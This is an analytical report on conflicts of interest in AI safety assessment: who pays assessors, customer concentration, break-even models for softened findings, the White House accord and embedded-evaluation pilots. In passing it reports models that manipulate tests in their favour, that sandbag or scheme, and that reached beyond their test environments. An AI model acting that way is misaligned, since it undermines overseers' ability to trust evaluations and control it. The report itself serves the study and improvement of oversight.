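# Conflicts of interest when AI labs pay their own safety assessors

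## Who assesses AI models, and who pays them

The companies that train the most capable AI models ("labs"), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bring in outside organizations to test those models for dangerous abilities and check the labs' safety claims. This report calls these organizations assessors, whether they are charities or businesses. Assessors that sell their work commercially are also called vendors. The lab usually picks the assessor and decides what it may see, and in many cases also pays it.

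Labs chose this arrangement themselves. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs a think tank on AI auditing. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he says that no one forces the companies to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules."

An AI lab that chooses and pays its own assessor is using an arrangement known in finance as issuer-pays. The term comes from credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond pays the agency that grades it. Issuer-pays creates a conflict of interest because the assessor owes readers an accurate report but also has a financial reason to please the lab. The conflict exists even if the assessor behaves perfectly. In practice, it matters if it leads to softening, which is any change that makes a published finding less unfavorable than the evidence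 warrants, including narrowing the tests in advance.

### What outside assessors do

The most familiar kind of assessment is the capability test, in which an outside team finds out what an early version of a model can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company arranged outside tests of whether GPT-5 could complete long tasks on its own, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work in biology or help with cyberattacks. Biology and cybersecurity teams tested versions with and without safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Several teams also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look for scheming and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model that has detected a test.

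OpenAI also invites specialists to try out scenarios from their field. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, a panel of biology experts worked with a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones, and scored how much its guidance would help a novice. Red-teamers, by contrast, look for ways to get past a model's safeguards.

In a methods review, the lab runs the experiment and outsiders examine how it was done. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI had its staff try to retrain it into a serious biological or cyber threat, to test whether a malicious user could. Few organizations outside the big labs have the equipment to repeat such work, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing results and methods with assessors and collecting their recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response and published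 which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

Finally, assessors review risk reports, in which labs argue that their models are safe enough. In October 2025, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and a summary of METR's part in the gpt-oss review.

Assessors depend on the lab more in some of these jobs than in others. A team running a capability test can bring its own questions and needs only the model from the lab, while a team reviewing methods or a risk report works mostly from evidence that the lab has produced and selected.

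Auditing, as its advocates define it, would go further than any of this. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. AVERI is his think tank, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. A paper released at its launch in January 2026 grades assurance from Level 1 to Level 4, with Level 4 strong enough to support an international treaty. According to Kahn, the outside testing that labs now buy resembles Level 1, which involves some third-party tests with limited access.

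### Private fault-finding and public assurance

A single contract with an assessor often covers two products, and the lab's interest in them differs. One is private fault-finding, in which the lab hires a team to break its safeguards before launch. The lab wants a long list of failures, because a flaw it can patch in private harms it much less than one a criminal finds later. A lenient assessor wastes the lab's money, so paying for this work creates little conflict of interest, and the lab has good reason to keep hiring the harshest testers it can find.

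The other product is public assurance, a statement that customers, regulators and investors can rely on. Brundage compares it to an independent laboratory's testing of a vacuum cleaner's battery, which means the buyer need not worry about fire. The conflict of interest matters mainly for this product, because an unfavorable finding can delay a launch or reduce sales, and the lab may therefore prefer a milder report.

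OpenAI uses outside assessments as evidence for its own release decisions. It also publishes summaries of the same assessments in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, partly to build trust. A team can therefore be blunt with the lab's engineers and still contribute to a gentle public summary. Softening is most likely to happen when private findings are prepared for publication or, earlier, when the lab and the assessors agree on what to test.

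The scope of an assessment deserves particular suspicion because it can mislead readers even when every statement in the report is true. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, does the testing and issues a favorable report. If major risks lay outside that scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Rechecking the evaluator's results would not expose the problem.

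This division has exceptions. A lab that must disclose the risks it knows about has some reason not to look too hard for them, even in private. A lab may also want strict public assurance if readers can tell a strict assessor from a lax one. Brundage expects pressure for strict audits from business customers, insurers and investors, who would be risking their own money by relying on them. That pressure would help only if these readers could see what the assessor examined and what the lab had excluded.

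### Who pays whom

OpenAI offers to compensate every outside assessor it works with, through direct payment, subsidized use of its models, or both, though some assessors decline. The company says that no payment depends on the result. This policy rules out bonuses for favorable results, the crudest form of conflict of interest, but OpenAI can still give the next contract to a different assessor.

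METR takes no money from AI companies. Donations fund it, along with a small contract from the European AI Office, the EU body in charge of rules for general-purpose models. Labs do give it substantial free tokens, the units used to meter model use. METR said in an earlier fundraising post that it was open to donations from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts stayed below half of its funding. It now refuses donations made by frontier-lab employees or at their direction.

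This kind of independence makes hiring harder. METR wants staff who could otherwise work at a frontier lab, and in the same post it said that fundraising limited its hiring, given what labs pay. It also conceded that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives."

AVERI studies auditing but does not audit anyone. It accepts API credits (prepaid use of a model) but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview with Brundage. It also accepts donations from current and former lab employees below executive rank, which METR would turn down. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, is a specialist insurer that writes standards for AI and sees audits as a way to check compliance with them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does take money from large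 AI companies, including Google, but most of its funding comes from grants and donations, according to its *Support us* page.

| Organization | Role | Cash terms with labs | Other support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Lab; commissions assessments | Offers pay to all its assessors, never contingent on results; some decline | Gives model credits, with or without cash |
| METR | Assessor | Accepts none | Donations; small European AI Office contract; free tokens from labs |
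| Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | Assessors whose work OpenAI cites | Covered by OpenAI's general offer; OpenAI does not identify who accepts | Model credits form part of the same offer |
| AVERI | Think tank; does not audit | Accepts none from frontier developers, per TBPN Digest | Foundations, individuals, an AI insurer, some lab employees; API credits |
| Epoch AI | Research group | Accepts some, including from Google | Mostly grants and donations; some government and other corporate contracts |

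OpenAI's account states that some assessors decline payment, but does not specify whether the assessor behind a particular assessment did. An assessor's legal form does not settle the question either. Transluce, which studies how AI models behave, is an independent nonprofit, but nonprofits can take fees from labs as easily as companies can.

Refusing cash from labs does not remove every tie to them. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluation groups as too close to the top labs. METR drew particular attention because it had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that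 Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials defend such ties more broadly by arguing that the field is small and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models. That is probably true, so a policy on money can address only part of the problem.

Closer working arrangements could add to conflicts of interest. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a lab with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The law professor Lilian Edwards called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, said in the same article that evaluators who share an office and a social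 life with the staff would find it hard to criticize the company. But working inside the lab would also give evaluators access to evidence and people they now struggle to reach.

### The White House accord

Until late 2026, labs largely decided for themselves whether to hire an assessor. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new official term for AI. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached beyond their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and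 appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies already took some of the steps or had promised to. Legal duties come from other sources, including California's SB 53, which has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

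Under the accord, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator," according to the text reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). That clause doesn't mention who pays. The White House then announced on 3 December that the six signatories (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, which it has absorbed) had agreed to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026. Hiring ordinarily means choosing and paying. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the announcement, doesn't mention fees or anyone outside the company approving the choice. The natural reading is that the accord extends issuer-pays to all six companies.

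The auditor's task is also narrower than the word "safety" suggests. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended," and the company decides what is intended. A lab with modest controls that work could pass. Because the auditor reports to the board committee, the audit looks like a private search for faults, but the signatories presented the whole package as a way to build trust with customers and the public. Softened findings are hardest to detect when an audit serves both purposes.

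The companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. A lab could therefore agree on the auditor's scope before settling the standards the auditor will check. The companies' board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

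The most direct objection to the accord came from Desai, who argued in November that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts. A developer could keep the promise with either a thorough audit or a superficial one. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and some of the proposed remedies (minimum qualifications, accreditation where appropriate) would favor such firms, so they should be treated with care. But the objection does not depend on trusting Desai, since the auditor clause uses the word "independent" without giving any test for it, and Krywko had reported before the signing that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit.

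The choice of auditors may worsen the conflict of interest. If the White House and the labs pass over groups such as METR as too close to the industry, the obvious alternatives are commercial firms. Curi mentions businesses and startups that already evaluate AI systems, including the defense contractor Booz Allen, which does so for clients. These firms may have fewer friends inside the labs, but they would be more likely than a donation-funded nonprofit to depend on the labs' fees.

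## How a few large customers gain power over an assessor

An assessor that earns most of its revenue from one lab may have to lay off staff if that lab leaves, so it has more reason to avoid annoying the lab than an assessor with hundreds of clients would. The degree to which a seller's revenue comes from a few buyers is called customer concentration. It tends to be high for vendors that specialize in frontier models because so few companies build such models.

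### Measuring dependence

The simplest measure of customer concentration is the largest customer's share of revenue. The Herfindahl index covers all customers by adding up the squares of their shares. An assessor that gets 60% of its revenue from one lab and 10% from each of four others scores 0.36 + (4 × 0.01) = 0.40. An assessor with ten equal customers scores 0.10. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized customers that would produce the same score, which is 2.5 for the first assessor and 10 for the second.

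The index is useful for comparing assessors, but the share of an assessor's revenue that comes from the lab under assessment is more useful for judging a particular report. If an assessor depends heavily on OpenAI and hardly at all on Google, its reports on OpenAI deserve a closer look than its reports on Google.

US accounting rules also apply their disclosure threshold to each customer separately. A public company must disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, along with the amount and the business segments involved. SuperfastCPA's *BAR CPA Practice Questions*, a study guide for accounting exams, gives the example of a manufacturer with $100 million in revenue. The manufacturer must disclose a customer that pays it $15 million, but not two customers that pay $8 million each.

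A client that brings in a small share of a firm's revenue can still bring in a large share for the people who do the work. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied the Big Five accounting firms, using the sales of the companies they audited as a stand-in for fees. No client made up even 0.2% of a firm's total. But local offices signed up the clients and issued the reports, and the average client made up about 8% of an office's total. Some offices had only one listed client. Losing a big client could reduce a local partner's income and staff while barely affecting the firm as a whole. If a large consultancy moves into AI assessment, its revenue could look just as diversified while the dozen people who test models depend on one lab for their jobs.

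Reynolds and Francis also mention an Australian auditing standard that warned audit offices against relying on one client for a significant portion of their fees, with 15% as a rule of thumb. An assessor that specializes in frontier AI would struggle to stay below that level. Suppose its only customers were the six signatories of the White House accord, and each paid it the same amount. Each would supply 16.7% of its revenue, which is above both the American and the Australian thresholds. The assessor would also have few other frontier companies to take on as customers.

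### What vendors disclose

Readers of an AI assessment can rarely look these figures up. *ASC 280 Segment Reporting* explains that the 10% rule applies to public companies, while private companies and nonprofits are only encouraged to follow it. Most specialist vendors are private and publish no such figure. Booz Allen is publicly traded, but a company that large could earn a lot from one lab before the lab accounted for 10% of its revenue.

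Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, has published its terms for paid work but hasn't published its accounts. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025), it generally asks clients to pay fair market value, refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and takes no grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, because it expected a nonprofit to struggle to meet growing demand. The announcement lists its investors, but not its revenue or any customer's share of it.

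Apollo's charitable income is easier to trace. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) reports that the grantmaker gave Apollo $1,535,480 to start up. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $2,178,700 for general support. There is no comparable public figure for Apollo's work for OpenAI, which has spanned several projects. In November 2026 the two companies began a pilot in which six Apollo staff work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint studies, including a stress test of OpenAI's training against scheming and research on how models behave when they suspect a test.

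Other vendors have confirmed that a lab paid them but have not said how much. Leonard Tang, the chief executive of Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that OpenAI had paid his firm to red-team GPT-4o. He also said the field needed a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest."

An outsider can therefore establish that several assessors have taken money from labs, or probably have, but cannot tell whether a given lab supplies 5% of an assessor's revenue or 80%. The assessor's incentives are very different in those two cases, as the next two parts of this section explain.

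### Why keeping a client is worth money

How much an assessor fears losing a client depends on future rent, the profit it expects from keeping that client above what it could earn elsewhere. An assessor that could replace a lost client the next day at the same profit would have little reason to fear losing one. The classic treatment comes from accounting, in DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) and a companion paper from the same year. Simunic and Stein (1986) explain the argument and object to parts of it in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*.

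DeAngelo assumes that a new auditor has to learn the client's business, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Bidders expect the later audits to cost less, and competition pushes the first year's fee below that year's cost. The winner makes the money back in later years by charging more than the work then costs. If the client leaves early, the auditor never recovers its investment. The client can use the threat of leaving, spoken or not, when the two disagree about what a report should contain.

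The auditor's other clients give it a reason to stay independent. If they discover that it bent the rules to keep one customer, they may leave, and the auditor would lose the future rent from them. DeAngelo treats this rent as a "collateral bond" that the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating. A large firm with many clients has more to forfeit and less to gain from pleasing any one of them, so DeAngelo concludes that large auditors will be more independent.

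Simunic and Stein point out that nobody had shown that auditors have a significant learning curve. The assumption is at least plausible for AI assessors, since a team must learn a lab's internal tools and build tests that run on them, but nobody seems to have measured their learning curve either. The incentive doesn't depend on a learning curve, however, because any profitable contract that would be hard to replace produces future rent.

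They also say the link between an auditor's size and its skill at finding problems is vague. DeAngelo defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. Having many clients strengthens an auditor's motive to report breaches but doesn't make it better at discovering them. An AI assessor whose income is spread across many clients could be honest and still miss a dangerous ability.

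Applied to AI assessment, DeAngelo's argument comes down to a comparison. Softening pays when:

**(rise in the chance of keeping the client) × (future rent from that client) > (chance of discovery) × (future rent lost from everyone else)**

This covers only the money. Professional pride and a wish to prevent harm can stop an assessor from softening its findings even when the left side is much larger, though these motives need to be stronger as the left side grows.

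### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an assessor has annual revenue of $10 million and keeps 30% of it as profit, all of which counts as future rent. It expects its client relationships to last another five years and discounts future money at 10% a year, so $1 of profit a year for five years is worth $3.79 today. A candid report lowers the lab's chance of renewing by 30 percentage points. If anyone discovers that the assessor softened a report, all its other clients leave.

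Suppose first that one lab supplies 60% of revenue and brings in $1.8 million of profit a year, worth about $6.82 million over the five years. Candor puts 30% of that at risk, an average loss of about $2.05 million. If the assessor softens its findings and is discovered, it loses the other clients, who are worth $4.55 million. Softening therefore pays unless the chance of discovery is higher than 45% ($2.05 million divided by $4.55 million).

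If the assessor instead has ten equal clients, each is worth $1.14 million over five years, and candor toward one costs about $0.34 million. If the assessor were caught not being candid, it would lose the other nine, worth $10.23 million. The break-even chance of discovery therefore falls to about 3%.

The profit margin, discount rate and number of years affect the dollar amounts but not the break-even chance of discovery, because they apply equally to both sides. The break-even is *d* × *s* / (1 − *s*), where *d* is the drop in the chance of renewal and *s* is the lab's share of revenue. It rises steeply as the share grows. If *d* is 30 percentage points, the break-even is 30% when the lab provides half of revenue and 120% when it provides 80%. A break-even above 100% means that softening is profitable even if discovery is certain.

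Other assumptions matter a lot, as these recalculations show:

| Assumption | Break-even with one lab at 60% | Break-even with ten equal clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 45% | 3.3% |
| Candor cuts the chance of renewal by 10 points | 15% | 1.1% |
| Candor cuts the chance of renewal by 60 points | 90% | 6.7% |
| Discovery costs only half of the other clients' rent | 90% | 6.7% |
| Discovery comes after two years, so the assessor keeps the other clients until then | 83% | 6.1% |
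| Discovery also costs the favored lab's business, which softening would otherwise have secured | 18% | 3.0% |

The last row matters most for a dependent assessor. A lab that buys public assurance has little use for an assessor nobody believes, so it too might drop a disgraced one. In that case, the risk of losing its biggest client is the assessor's strongest reason to avoid a scandal, and the break-even falls by more than half.

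Some evidence suggests that auditors can lose clients by reporting candidly. Reynolds and Francis cite research showing that companies change auditors more often after receiving a "going concern" report, which warns that the company may not survive the coming year. No one knows how large this effect is for AI assessors, or how likely anyone would be to discover that an assessor had softened its findings.

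The chance of being exposed probably varies with how the assessor softens its assessment. Repeating a test can expose a false score, but it won't reveal that the scope left out the worrying test. An assessor might reasonably put its chance of being exposed for a narrow scope below even the 3% threshold.

### What raises the pressure

Many assessors can also sell a lab training data, private red-teaming or monitoring tools, because they know how to write hard tasks and break safeguards. Each sale adds to the future rent that a candid report puts at risk. If one client of the assessor with ten equal clients also buys $3 million of training data a year at the same margin, candor toward that lab costs $1.36 million, and the break-even rises from about 3% to 13%. A reader who saw only the assessment fees would miss this, because the lab still pays just a tenth of them.

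The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors and other research organizations, addresses this problem in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The forum wants teams that work inside labs to have no "other significant commercial business" with those labs. That clause doesn't define how much business is significant.

Assessment may be hard to separate from contract work, as shown by Goodfire, one of the four organizations that OpenAI chose in November for its first embedded assessments. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will use its software platform to help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, comments that this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also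 relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor hoping for an offer of that size could lose far more than its fees by displeasing the lab, though Goodfire's reported refusal suggests that it wasn't seeking one.

Apollo now has a separate team building tools to monitor AI agents. It is giving priority to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage," a description that fits the labs it assesses. Apollo hasn't named any lab as a buyer. Its published conflict-of-interest terms cover grants and investments from organizations it evaluates but do not mention product sales.

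Competition also makes it riskier for an assessor to write a harsh report. A lab with no other vendor may complain about the report but renew anyway. If a cheaper, more lenient rival is available, the report might reduce the chance of renewal by 60 points instead of 30, which would double the dependent assessor's break-even to 90%. Assessors can also honestly disagree about how many attempts to give a model or what counts as a dangerous answer. A lab that keeps rehiring those with gentler methods will get softer reports, even if it never asks for leniency and every assessor believes its own report.

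Competition also lowers an assessor's profits, which makes any one client less valuable but shrinks the collateral bond too. An assessor that earns barely more than its costs has little to lose if other clients leave, so thin margins do not protect it from a client's influence.

An assessor can avoid depending on labs by relying on donations, as METR does, but those donations can also come from a few large donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the funding and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organizations and found many links to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the assessors, and invites readers to imagine the same structure with BP and Shell as the companies.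 Under METR's own policy, the question is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment," and Bak-Coleman thinks the answer may be yes.

These links justify disclosure, but they are weak evidence that an assessor has softened its findings. A donor with a stake in a lab has a less direct interest in the report than the lab does, and usually has many other reasons to give. Some give because they fear that AI could be catastrophic, and an assessor eager to please them might exaggerate the danger.

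### Why an assessor might hold firm

A lab that drops a candid assessor has to find a replacement who can do the work. According to an August 2026 opinion article in Fortune, most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. The few outsiders who have it are hard to replace, which gives a lab less power over them. The White House accord may strengthen their position further in the short run, because six companies have promised to hire an auditor by the same date.

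This is a good reply where the lab needs the assessor's skill. A company that wants to know whether its safeguards work needs a team that knows how to break them, not a general consultant. The reply is less convincing for public assurance because the accord sets no qualifications. A lab could do the difficult testing with its own staff and hire a less specialized firm to sign the report. Skilled assessors may also become less scarce. The Fortune article supports a bill called the FRONTIER Act partly because the bill would create a market for independent verification and draw more people into the field.

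By DeAngelo's own argument, an assessor's need to protect its reputation should limit a large customer's power over it. Simunic and Stein note that in DeAngelo's account clients will not pay the price of an independent audit to an auditor they regard as a "cheater." A softened report is worth buying only while readers think it is candid, so an assessor known for leniency has little to sell. Large clients may even make an assessor more careful. Reynolds and Francis argue that a botched audit of a famous company does more damage to an auditor's reputation and exposes it to bigger lawsuits. They found that Big Five offices treated their larger clients more strictly, though later research on auditors complicates this result.

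Reputation keeps assessors honest only if outsiders can eventually tell soft reports from candid ones. Company audits come under scrutiny when a business that looked healthy goes bankrupt, but fewer events test AI assessments in this way. A model may have a dangerous ability for months before anyone uses that ability. By then the lab may have replaced the model, leaving people to argue over whether the original test should have caught the problem.

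Apollo's dealings with OpenAI offer one encouraging example. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it if they did. An assessor that normally asks for pay thus criticized a repeat client in the middle of a job. However, OpenAI had agreed beforehand that Apollo could discuss the conditions of its work, and the complaint was about access. Publishing an unfavorable finding about a model would be a harder test of Apollo's independence, and Apollo has not yet published its two reports from the pilot.

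Assessors aren't always under pressure to soften their findings. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that dramatic findings about what a model can do often suit its developer, because even frightening results show that the model is capable. A lab that wants investors to believe it is close to human-level AI may be happy to publish a result showing that its model can plan and scheme. Reporting such findings candidly might improve an assessor's chance of having its contract renewed, and the assessor could then be tempted to exaggerate them. A lab gains no such advantage from a report that its safeguards failed or that its staff ignored a warning. Softening is therefore a greater worry in assessments of safeguards and company practices than in tests of raw ability.

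Finally, labs compete fiercely and probably tell each other little about their vendors. If so, an assessor that upsets one lab can still work for the rest. If word of a harsh report also cut the chance of renewal by five percentage points at each of the other nine clients in the example, the cost of candor would rise from $0.34 million to $0.85 million and the break-even from 3% to 8%. The labs do have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which has published a report on how its members use outside assessments, but sharing general practices is very different from keeping a blacklist of assessors.

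But the same secrecy protects an assessor that has been too lenient. The risk of losing other clients deters leniency only if those clients find out about it, and a lab that received a flattering report has no reason to tell its competitors how it got one.

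## Model access and prestige as payment in kind

A lab can't threaten to stop paying an assessor that takes no fees, but the assessor still depends on the lab for access to a model before launch. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen unpaid assessments between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked in partnership with the developer on twelve of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR could test without an invitation because anyone can download the weights.

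### What only the lab can give

Access is one of several things a lab can offer in place of cash. Some have a rough substitute outside the lab, though usually a worse or more expensive one:

| What the lab supplies | Why the assessor wants it | Nearest substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-release access | A finding can still delay or change the launch | The public version, after launch; nothing for models used only inside the lab |
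| Raw reasoning records | They may reveal scheming or sandbagging | Summaries of the reasoning, or the answers alone |
| Free tokens and compute | The team can run many attempts at each task | Paying for them out of donations |
| Time | The team can adapt its tests and repeat failed runs | More testing after launch |
| Staff to talk to | They know where the problems are | Former employees |
| A named place in the release documents | It shows donors and officials that the work counts | The assessor's own publications |
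| Future jobs | They offer the assessor's staff good pay and interesting work | Jobs at other labs, universities or public bodies |

METR uses free tokens from labs for its own research and engineering as well as for assessments, so a lab that stopped supplying them would raise the cost of work unrelated to that lab's models.

The lab also controls the publicity. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers and said that it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant," which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. For a young organization, a mention in a famous model's launch documents is probably worth more than any advertising it could afford.

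### Why no one needs to make a threat

An assessor who has finished testing one model may hope to test the next, but the lab has promised nothing. If no invitation comes, the cause might be a tight launch schedule, a security worry or annoyance at the last report, and the assessor may never learn which. Outsiders won't notice, because nobody announces that an assessor wasn't invited. The assessor therefore has good reason to consider how the lab will react to each paragraph of the report, especially where milder wording would be just as easy to defend.

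METR has described this pressure in its own work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected the exercise. It let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

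METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice. Holding unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones would count as softening, but readers can't tell whether METR did this. The other two choices are worse for readers. A regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards. And if a company with bad results had withdrawn silently, the report would have made the industry look safer than it was.

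The break-even formula for softening, *d* × *s* / (1 − *s*), also works for an unpaid assessor if *s* is the lab's share of the assessor's access rather than of its revenue. Suppose an assessor values access to four labs equally, and candor toward one of them lowers the chance of another invitation by 30 percentage points. Softening benefits the assessor unless the chance of discovery is above 10%. If the assessor also has donors whom it values as much as all four labs' access combined, and who would leave after a scandal, the break-even falls to about 4%, so a much smaller chance of discovery is enough to deter softening.

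### The time allowed for testing o3

A lab can also influence a result by allowing little time for testing. After OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* relayed METR's complaint that it had less time to test them than earlier models such as o1. METR expected that o3 could score higher with more elicitation, meaning work on the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability. It also warned that pre-release testing alone was not enough to manage the risks.

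If a dangerous ability takes a month to bring out, a team with a week will probably miss it. METR had limited time to test o3 but still made an unwelcome finding, that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favor.

OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. It told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 (versions saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch. This doesn't contradict METR's complaint, since a team can have the right model for too short a time. A short test doesn't show that a lab wanted to hide something, because longer tests take up its employees' time and can delay a release. But the lab decides whether a better test is worth the time and delay, and the assessor has to accept that decision or decline the work.

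### From employee-like access to the pilots

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised assessors much deeper access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded assessment. He promised the assessors "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

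Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it probably has reasons beyond any assessment fee to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

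Anthropic then gave access to METR, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian report on the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

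Anthropic wrote that assessors should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team meets the financial part of that test better than most, but it works on Anthropic's laptops and systems, so its operational independence is doubtful.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concluded that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. The objection about authority is hard to answer, because a bank can't remove its supervisor for writing a harsh report, whereas METR is inside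 Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November, with pilots for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that depending on the job, assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and may set its own priorities within that run.

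But the assessors had far less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots.

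Apollo's account of its own terms supports part of this criticism. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious worry would therefore have to raise it with OpenAI's knowledge, which may especially deter those with the most to tell. A 1 October post listed in Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) argued that embedded assessors need "persistent, deep access" to check a lab's claims about scheming. Six weeks later Apollo accepted a four-month pilot with much tighter limits. Accepting was probably sensible, since refusing might have left Apollo with no access at all, but it shows how little an assessor can insist on.

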